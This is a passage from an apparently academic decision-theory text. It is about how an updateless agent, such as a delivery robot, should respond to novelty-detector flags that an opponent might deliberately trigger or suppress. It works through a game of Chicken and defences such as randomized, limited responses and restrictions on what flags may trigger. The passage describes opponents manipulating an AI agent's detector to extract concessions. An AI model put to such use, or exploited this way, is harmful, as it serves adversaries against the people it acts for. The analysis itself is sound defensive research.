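If nobody can predict the open-minded Alice, the right side of the condition is zero, and she should swerve whenever *s* is greater than *d*, as an updating agent would. A delivery robot that meets a goat is in this position, because the goat isn't acting on a prediction of the robot's policy. Being updateless therefore gives the robot no reason to resist a flag caused by the goat. Being updateless matters only when the flag might come from somebody who has anticipated the robot's response.

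### Flags that somebody causes

A predictor in Macé and colleagues' model has to make an open-minded Alice think of the crazy type to exploit her. If a flag alone can change her policy, he only has to do something that doesn't fit her model. He doesn't have to make it believable, because she has no hypothesis whose plausibility she could check. Vierø mentions a 2007 model by Ozbay in which an opponent's announcements can make a player aware of new possibilities, but an announcement has content that the player can assess before reacting.

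Galperti (2019), in *Persuasion*, identifies when a persuader gains by changing a listener's worldview with evidence against it, and when he does better to conceal that evidence and exploit the existing worldview. Opponents of a machine with a detector could use either method. One might trigger a flag to win a concession, while another might make everything look ordinary so that the machine keeps a policy that suits the opponent.

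False alarms have a similar effect even without an opponent. In the earlier example, 495 of a detector's 575 flags were false alarms. If the machine reconsidered its policy after every flag, it would have no settled policy.

But if a flag changes the policy by adding a catch-all to the agent's prior, only the first flag can do this. The agent can then choose a policy that covers every later flag. An agent that also raised *q* after each new flag would be updating on evidence, not becoming aware of anything further. False alarms could still do harm, but only through the action the policy prescribes for flags, and the agent can weigh that harm when it sets the policy.

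Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, considers a decision-maker who follows Bayes' rule until his model fails a statistical test, and then forms a new one. If these changes are rare, he is almost consistent over time, and a bookmaker who exploits the inconsistency can win only small amounts. This is some reassurance for an agent whose model fails once in several years. But small losses could add up for an agent that formed a new model at each of 575 flags, and an opponent who can cause flags also controls how often they occur.

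### Limits on what a flag may change

The unexploitable version of open-minded updatelessness can remove the incentive to cause flags, because Alice then keeps to her old policy and dares. But she then crashes into every unknown driver who keeps going.

She would also have to judge who might have caused the flag. An ordinary goat in the robot's way isn't an attempt to exploit it, so the robot could safely revise its policy. But an opponent might leave an odd-looking object in the road to make the robot stop, and a score below a threshold doesn't distinguish the two cases.

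A less drastic remedy is to limit in advance how strongly the agent responds to flags. Suppose Alice commits to swerving on 80% of flags, using a random draw that nobody can foresee, and the normal predictor has the same payoffs as she does. If he dares, he has a 20% chance of a crash and loses 2 on average. He loses only 1 by swerving, so he swerves. Against a driver who never gives way, Alice loses 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 10 = 2.8 on average.

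| When he dares, Alice will | Normal predictor | Driver who never gives way | Expected utility, *q* = 5% | Expected utility, *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −0.50 | −2.00 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Swerve 80% of the time | 0 | −2.8 | −0.14 | −0.56 |

The limited response does better than either simple response at both values of *q*. Macé and colleagues compare only policies without randomness, so their threshold of 1/10 doesn't apply here. Swerving less than 90% of the time deters the normal predictor, and swerving 80% of the time is better than always swerving if *q* is below about 36%. A search for an explanation could work the same way, as long as it succeeds less than 90% of the time and the predictor can't foresee when it will succeed.

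This works only if the predictor knows about the limit and Alice really does dare when the draw requires it, even though the other driver may be one who never gives way. She also needs to know the predictor's payoffs. If he minded a crash half as much, she could swerve on at most 80% of flags without encouraging him to dare.

*The Perils of Overreaction* (2024) supports a similar limit on beliefs. It proves that nobody can exploit an agent if and only if she underreacts to information, which roughly means that her beliefs move towards what Bayes' rule would give but not past it. In the earlier example, a flag should have raised the probability of novelty from 1% to 14%. An agent that moved to 10% would be safe, but one that moved to 50% could be exploited. The theorem covers evidence about possibilities the agent already has in mind, so it applies best to flags the agent planned for. When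 a flag adds the catch-all itself, the agent has no earlier probability to update.

Designers could also restrict which actions a flag can trigger. They might let the robot respond to a flag by slowing down, saving an image or asking a person, which all sacrifice little, but not by accepting worse terms in a negotiation. Such a rule makes flags less useful to opponents and false alarms less harmful. It helps little in Chicken, where Alice has only two actions and either may turn out very badly.

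Another possibility is to let the agent revise its policy only when nobody has interfered with it. Steele and Stefánsson make a similar exception in *Beyond Uncertainty*, where an agent need not defer to her future self if she expects an "epistemic interference", such as a mind-altering drug, to affect how she thinks. But this wouldn't protect Alice from an opponent who surprises her on purpose by showing her something real, because he leaves her reasoning intact. The exception would also have to cover true evidence that an opponent had selected.
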